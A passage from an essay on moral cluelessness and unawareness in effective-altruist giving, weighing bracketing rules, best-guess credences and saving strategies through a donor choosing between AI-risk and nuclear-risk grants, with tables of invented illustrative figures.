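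DiGiovanni answers that unawareness comes in degrees. The sandwich choice is safe because people understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches without disaster, so filling in the missing details differently would almost never change the decision. Choices about the whole future lack both kinds of support, so the answer depends on how the details are filled in. His threshold is the point where a comparison becomes sensitive to arbitrary choices about those details. A critic can respond that you can't measure what you are unaware of, so you can't know that your unawareness about sandwiches is small. But this objection would undermine everyday decisions without justifying long-term ones, and most people would rather go on treating everyday decisions as justified.

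DiGiovanni also cites past arguments whose conclusions were later reversed. When West asked him for the clearest case, he suggested campaigns to eat less beef. People who give up beef may eat chicken instead, and because chickens are so much smaller, many more animals suffer. He also mentions early warnings about dangerous AI, which may have encouraged people to found AI companies.

West disagreed, saying that the people involved had usually known about these risks but misjudged their size. Brian Tomasik had written about the problem of smaller animals in 2007, and Nick Bostrom had coined "attention hazard", the danger of drawing notice to a harmful idea, in 2011. In West's experience, people at effective altruism conferences now discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, and few considerations are entirely new. DiGiovanni counts such cases as coarse awareness, because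 people had a vague idea of the risk but not of how it would come about.

West's examples weaken the evidence for a large catch-all. They help less with the donor's ranking, because a known risk of unknown size can widen the set as much as a catch-all can. They also cover only a couple of decades, and the reader who suggested gunpowder thought the fair comparison was with plans made a thousand years ago.

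### Are some actions obviously better?

Many people think the conclusion is the best evidence against the argument. They reason that if three plausible premises imply that preventing a nuclear war is no better than doing nothing, one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni lists Mogensen and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell among those who make this reply.

He answers that people can't just see that an action has better total consequences, as they might see that one object is larger than another. The total depends on weighing all the consequences, so a belief about it is only as good as the beliefs about its parts. He doesn't dismiss intuitions in general, but thinks this sum is far too complicated for intuition to judge.

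The reply is strongest for distant consequences. Preventing a nuclear war obviously saves a great many people alive today. Much of the certainty that we should prevent one may come from that fact, or from a duty to prevent mass killing, and both remain reasons to act even if DiGiovanni's conclusion is right. Someone who is equally sure that prevention is better in total, over all future time, needs a further reason for that confidence.

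### The August 2026 competition

The EA Forum's competition tested whether anyone could defeat the argument. According to PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), it offered up to $50,000, beyond the ordinary prizes, for a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution. Aldred and Tremlett report that none of the 76 entries won this prize, which remains on offer. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays, but their minds "have not been significantly changed".

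This is weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and Clifton, another, had supplied key points for the 2025 essays. The third, Mogensen, had no part in those essays, though his own paper defends a related conclusion. As the judges describe them, none of the winning essays claims that people understand the consequences well enough to compare actions. Thornley's looks for options that are never best, Vinding's for degrees of preference, and the third concerns bracketing, which means basing a choice only on the consequences one is not clueless about. The empirical premise therefore went unrefuted largely because the winners argued about other things.

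Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, defends ignoring the problem on pragmatic grounds, which may be the most common reaction. DiGiovanni had already objected that "ignoring it" could mean several things. A donor who rejects the normative premise, and leaves out consequences that are too unclear to weigh, should arguably favour causes that help people soon. A donor who rejects the conceptual premise, and forms a best guess about everything, should count even the strangest considerations, such as what alien civilisations would do with the space that humans leave empty. A donor who accepts both premises might still find that a few cautious steps, such as saving the money until the consequences are clearer, don't depend on arbitrary guesses.

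## Choosing when long-run effects cannot be compared

Even if nobody can compare the long-run effects of AI work and nuclear work, the donor still has to choose which to fund. One response is to leave those effects out of the decision. Many people who accept that the distant results of buying malaria nets are unknowable still think a donor should buy nets rather than pay to grant a sick child's wish. Bracketing turns this attitude into a rule that the donor should choose based only on the consequences about which they aren't clueless.

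### Two versions of bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, sort the consequences of an action by who receives them. In their model, a donor can buy malaria nets, worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, or pay for a wish, worth 1 to a child who is ill. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish and anything from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets, because saving lives might increase the population. The wish has a total expected value of 6 and the nets a value between −60 and 15, so the two are incomparable. But the nets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second, and only the effect on future generations is unclear. If that effect is set aside, the nets are better because they are worth 10 and the wish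 is worth 1.

In larger cases there are two ways to decide whom to set aside. Bottom-up bracketing drops each person for whom the comparison is unclear, meaning that the probability functions disagree about which option is better for that person, and adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing finds every group for which the total effect is clear, and keeps those that are not part of a larger group with a clear total effect. It ranks one option above another if the first is better for at least one of these groups and the second is better for none.

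The two versions can disagree. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of some claim could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | A, if the claim is true | A, if it is false | B, if the claim is true | B, if it is false | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Unclear |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Unclear |
| All three | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 | B |

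Bottom-up bracketing drops persons 2 and 3 and chooses A because it is better for person 1. Top-down bracketing chooses B because there is a clear verdict for the whole group. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version because B has the higher total whether or not the claim is true. The top-down version never overrules a clear verdict about the whole group.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize in the August 2026 competition, defends the version they rejected. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Person 1 could complain if the donor chose B. Given what the donor knows, Persons 2 and 3 could not complain about either choice, so nobody has an objection to A. B wins only if the theory pools Persons 2 and 3, who separately give no reason to choose it.

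But the donor knows that one of those two people will lose out on 20 under A. One of the competition's judges illustrated this by giving the name Twiggy to whoever would end up with 20 under B. A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the verdict depends on how the donor identifies people.

Still, working person by person answers DiGiovanni's earlier worry that a donor could divide up the consequences to get the answer they wanted. The donor could say that nets clearly save lives and everything else is unclear, or just as easily that nets clearly make some particular utopia less likely and everything else is unclear. Impartial Partially replies that the division into people is fixed in advance, and that each person's whole prospects count, including distant effects.

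### Will bracketing give an answer?

Clifton, who co-wrote the original paper, found the essay compelling but doubted that its rule would guide real choices. Suppose Alice will live happily if the donor chooses A and will never exist if the donor chooses B. If never existing counts as zero welfare, A is clearly better for Alice, so she stays in the comparison. Enormous numbers of other possible people also stay in, some better off under A and others under B, so the total is as unclear as before.

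*Impartial Partially* doubts that people who never exist have any level of welfare. But ignoring everyone whose existence depends on the donor's choice would also mean ignoring a person who would exist only to suffer, and on the essay's view the donor has a reason to prevent that life. If that reason conflicts with saving somebody from malaria and nobody can weigh the two, the essay treats either choice as permissible. This position is consistent, but it concedes much of Clifton's point. DiGiovanni expects that the best-motivated versions of bracketing won't guide action, because even a gift of malaria nets is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

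The donor could instead sort consequences by region of space and time. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less technical account of the theory, Clifton (2025) thinks this is much more likely to produce verdicts, since a region exists whichever option the donor chooses. But regions, unlike people, don't seem to matter morally. Clifton leaves the choice open.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In a two-person example from Kollin and colleagues, A is better than B by 1 for the first person, and B is better than C by 1 for that person. The effect on the second person is unclear in both comparisons, so bracketing ranks A above B and B above C. But C is better than A by at least 6 for the two people together, so it ranks above A. To prevent anyone from exploiting the circle through a series of trades, they first discard any plan that the donor would have a clear reason, counting all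 consequences, to abandon partway. They then apply bracketing to the remaining plans. They suspect that their rule still goes wrong when the donor can gather information.

### Deaths among people now alive

Suppose the donor sets aside all future people and counts only deaths among the 8 billion alive now. A nuclear war that humanity survives then matters far more than it did when the donor cared mainly about extinction. Suppose a nuclear war that kills a quarter of those people has a 5% chance on P1 and a 30% chance on P2, P3 and P4. Suppose also that the chances of existential catastrophe are the same as before, that either existential catastrophe would kill everyone, and that each grant again removes one thousandth of the danger it targets. On P1, the nuclear grant saves 0.05 × 2 billion × 0.001, or 100,000 lives, from such wars, plus the 16,000 from before.

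| Function | AI grant | Nuclear grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40 | 116 | Nuclear |
| P2 | 160 | 680 | Nuclear |
| P3 | 1,600 | 680 | AI |
| P4 | 40 | 680 | Nuclear |

*Thousands of expected lives saved among people now alive, in invented figures.*

The grants are still incomparable, but the nuclear grant now leads on three functions instead of one. The 30% is high. It is close to the highest chance of a large-scale war in the donor's own nuclear chain (73% × 50%, or about 36%), and experts in the 2022 tournament gave only an 8% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. But the pattern doesn't depend on a figure that high. The nuclear grant leads on P1 if the chance of such a war is above 1.2%, on P2 if it is above 4%, on P3 only if it is above 76%, and on P4 whatever the chance.

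The assumption that an AI catastrophe kills everyone matters more. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while most people stayed alive. If an AI catastrophe would kill fewer than 42.5% of people, the nuclear grant is also ahead on P3 and ranks first. On the other hand, the table leaves out AI disasters that kill many people without ending civilisation, although the tournament's experts thought an AI catastrophe four times as likely as extinction from AI. If there were a 5% chance of an AI disaster that killed a quarter of humanity, and the AI grant removed a thousandth of that risk too, the grant would save another 100,000 lives in expectation and be ahead on P1.

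Bracketing depends on who would die as well as on the total number of deaths. If everyone has the same one-in-four chance of dying in the smaller war, each person's prospects follow the same pattern as the table. The comparison is then unclear for every person and every group, so neither version of bracketing gives a ranking.

Suppose instead that the war would kill everyone in the quarter of humanity living near likely targets, and nobody else. On P3, a person in that quarter has a 31% chance of dying in one of the two nuclear wars and a 20% chance of dying from AI. The nuclear grant is therefore better for that person on P3, and it is also better on the other functions, by a wider ratio. For the remaining 6 billion people, the AI grant is better on P1, P2 and P3 and the nuclear grant is better on P4, so the comparison is unclear. Bottom-up bracketing drops the 6 billion and ranks the nuclear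 grant first. Top-down bracketing gives the same ranking, because on P4 the nuclear grant is better for everyone, so the AI grant isn't clearly better for any group.

Oddly, a donor who uses bracketing can lose this ranking by ruling out a probability function, which can never happen under maximality. If the donor finds good evidence against P4, the most sceptical view of AI relative to nuclear war, the AI grant becomes clearly better for the 6 billion. They come back into the comparison, the total effect is unclear again, and the nuclear grant no longer ranks above the AI grant. It is hard to see why a donor should trust a preference for nuclear work that would disappear on learning only that AI was more dangerous than P4 allowed.

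Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to shape the far future. A reader of Clifton's account objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive the nets, so leaving out the far future needn't count against AI work. DiGiovanni replied that somebody would first have to name a project that lowers AI risk in expectation, and he doubts anyone can. The project would also have to help the people who remain in the comparison more than the alternatives would, and he expects the best animal welfare work to be hard to beat.

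The first of these doubts also applies to nuclear work, since cutting arsenals might weaken deterrence. If some function in the set makes the nuclear grant harmful even to people living near the targets, the comparison becomes unclear for them too. A donor who accepts bracketing and takes both risks of backfiring seriously would probably fund something like malaria nets instead of AI or nuclear work. Clifton warns that even then the donor can't ignore knock-on effects, for example if the people saved eat more meat and more farmed animals suffer.

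### Acting on a best guess

A donor who finds this too elaborate can pick weights for P1 to P4 and calculate. With equal weights, counting only existential catastrophes and the people alive now, the AI grant is worth 460,000 lives on average and the nuclear grant 64,000. Also counting the war that kills a quarter of humanity raises the nuclear grant to 539,000, which puts it ahead.

But a donor who acts on a best guess has no reason to leave out future people. The average AI risk across the four functions is 5.75%, and the average nuclear risk is 0.8%. Every billion future lives at stake in an existential catastrophe therefore adds 57,500 expected lives saved to the AI grant and 8,000 to the nuclear grant. The AI grant has the higher expected value once about 1.6 billion future lives are at stake, which is very few by the standards of this literature.

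The weak point is again the sign of the future's value. With the earlier figure of 100 trillion future lives and a credence of 50.001% that they would be good rather than equally bad, the future is worth 2 billion lives on balance, and the AI grant leads by 575,000 to 555,000. With a credence of 49.99%, the AI grant does harm and the donor should fund nuclear work. Few people's best guess would be so close to one half, and at 60% the AI grant is far ahead. So the method gives most donors a clear answer, but that answer relies heavily on a credence that nobody knows how to check.

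Lewis and Shulman defend the method by its results, but their argument may assume the exact weights it is meant to justify. DiGiovanni considers the reply that beliefs about a new decision should match the frequencies in some class of past ones. But then the dispute is about exact beliefs again, and defenders of sets of probabilities deny that any such class exists for human extinction.

Forecasters' track record supports exact numbers for inputs such as the chance of a nuclear exchange in the next five years, but the ranking above depends on whether the distant future would be good.

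In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Lewis describes the problem as one of fragile credences, which further thought would change, rather than one that requires ranges of probabilities. His example is whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thinking would move his central estimate but leave him nearly as uncertain as before. He therefore wants people to spend more time on such questions instead of stopping at their best guess.

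*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry about cluelessness to radical scepticism, the doubt that an external world exists. If people could believe only what they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would believe almost nothing. The comparison is a good reason not to demand proof. It does less to show that any particular guess about the far future is reasonable, because belief in the external world has support that guesses about the year 10,000 lack.

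DiGiovanni asks donors to at least be honest about their reasons. A donor who funds AI work because nobody has suggested anything better may make the same grant as one who has weighed all the consequences, but the first is more likely to notice when something better appears.

### Saving, research and building capacity

If the donor can't tell which grant is better, it may seem wise to keep the money and learn more. Vinding, whose essay proposed preferences that come in degrees, recommends research to improve the comparisons, including better decision rules and ways of handling unawareness. He also recommends building up flexible resources, mainly money and capable people, that altruists can use later for whatever turns out to be best. He would also put some money into the best-supported projects, in proportion to how well supported they are.

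Vinding's main argument is that discoveries that have reversed earlier judgments give us reason to distrust any project whose value depends on one particular causal story. He thinks they are a much weaker objection to money and expertise that people can redirect after the next discovery. He adds that the relevant research is young and neglected, so early work may achieve a lot, and that future AI systems may speed it up.

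The AI and nuclear grants illustrate what waiting has to achieve. Suppose the donor saves the money for some years, then learns for certain which of P1 to P4 is right and funds the better grant. The donor would learn far less from real research. Suppose also that the delay reduces the good the money could do by a tenth, because a catastrophe may come first. The table again counts only existential catastrophes.

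| Choice | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grant now | 40 | 160 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Nuclear grant now | 16 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Save, learn, then choose | 36 | 144 | 1,440 | 72 |

*Thousands of expected lives saved, in invented figures.*

Saving the money is incomparable with both grants. It does worse than the AI grant on three functions and worse than the nuclear grant on P4. A donor who gives the four functions equal weight should fund AI now, because that saves an average of 460,000 lives, compared with 423,000 if the donor waits. Waiting would be better only if the delay reduced the lives saved by less than about 2%, since the information changes the decision only on P4. Evidence that arrived without delay would never hurt this donor, but here the delay reduces the number of lives the money can save.

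The result changes if money will do more good later. A reader of Vinding's essay pointed out that technical progress can make the same project much cheaper, as AI has done for software. If waiting made the money 10% more effective after allowing for the danger, saving would rank first on all four functions. The same reader noted that some opportunities disappear in the meantime. This may be especially true of AI safety if transformative AI arrives soon, because money saved until 2040 can't influence how developers build systems in 2030.

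DiGiovanni objects that saving and capacity building also have unknown side effects. A larger pool of money and talent may change who holds influence at a critical moment, and nobody can say in which direction. If waiting makes the money 10% more effective, the smallest lead for saving is 4,000 lives, on P1, so an unforeseen side effect with an expected loss of more than 4,000 lives on that function would undo the ranking. For example, a commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* suggested that a growing store of resources might attract groups with military or political power. The donor's successors might also use the money for purposes the donor would reject. Vinding answers this last point by citing long-term studies in which people's ranking of their values stays fairly stable through adulthood and concern for others tends to grow with age.

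Vinding accepts that the side effects may be large, but thinks they only weaken the donor's reason and don't remove it. DiGiovanni replies that the ranges are so vague that even the direction of a weak preference is unclear, and that anyone who exempts a particular strategy has to explain why its side effects are smaller or better understood. That explanation seems possible for a small donor who quietly puts money aside for a few years, but it is much harder to give for a programme that recruits hundreds of people into AI policy.

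### Other moral reasons

The argument from unawareness leaves other moral reasons in place, such as promises or duties to people alive today. These reasons are hard to combine with an impartial view that gives no verdict.

A natural method is to score each option on every moral view and average the scores, weighted by how much the donor trusts each view. Suppose the donor gives 60% weight to an impartial view on which the nuclear grant's lead over the AI grant is anywhere from −100 to 100, and 40% to a view on which the lead is 10. The average lead runs from −56 to 64, so it doesn't rank the grants, even though the second view does. The same problem can arise with acts that are obviously wrong. In an example of DiGiovanni's, somebody kicks a puppy and shocks a bystander who works in AI safety into working harder. On an impartial view, we can't rule out that the kick is for the best, and averaging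 may not settle that it is wrong either.

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni 2025) proposes applying bracketing to moral views instead of people. The donor looks for the largest groups of views that, taken together, prefer one option, and follows them if they agree. In both examples the rule drops the impartial view, so the donor funds nuclear work and people may not kick the puppy. With three or more options, the rule discards option A if some option B beats both A and every option A beats. Where the scores allow it, the rule then ranks the remaining options by their total lead over the others.

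The verdict can depend on how the donor divides up moral views. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either tell the press or report it internally. If her two moral views are a mild form of consequentialism and virtue ethics, both actions are permissible. If she splits each view into two more specific ones, only one action is permissible. DiGiovanni leaves the general problem to later work, but argues that no sensible division would permit the most obvious wrongs.

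A more serious difficulty for the donor is that some of the remaining views may favour the far future. A view that uses exact credences can rank the options, and with trillions of lives potentially at stake, it may outweigh every other view even if the donor gives it little weight. DiGiovanni replies that figures from different views are not on the same scale, and that the reasons behind them matter. A 50% credence that a coin will land heads has much better support than a 50% credence that AI will disempower humanity. He therefore thinks that bracketing among views plausibly favours helping people soon. Someone who finds exact credences reasonable has no reason to discount them in this way, and would choose the AI grant by the same rule.

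DiGiovanni makes an exception for cases in which following the other views requires little sacrifice. He thinks, for example, that if a friend on the safety team at an AI company urgently needs advice, the rule would require giving the advice that views focused on the far future recommend.

Neither grant is wrong in the way kicking a puppy is, so common-sense morality permits both. A duty to protect people now living doesn't favor either one, because across the donor's four functions the nuclear grant saves anywhere from 920,000 fewer lives than the AI grant to 640,000 more. The rule may therefore set that duty aside along with the impartial view. To choose, the donor would need a more specific reason. A citizen of a nuclear-armed state might feel partly responsible for weapons held in their name, and someone who made a fortune from AI might feel the same about AI. If no other view favors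 one grant, the rule lets the donor choose on that basis, so two donors with identical beliefs about both dangers could rightly fund different causes.
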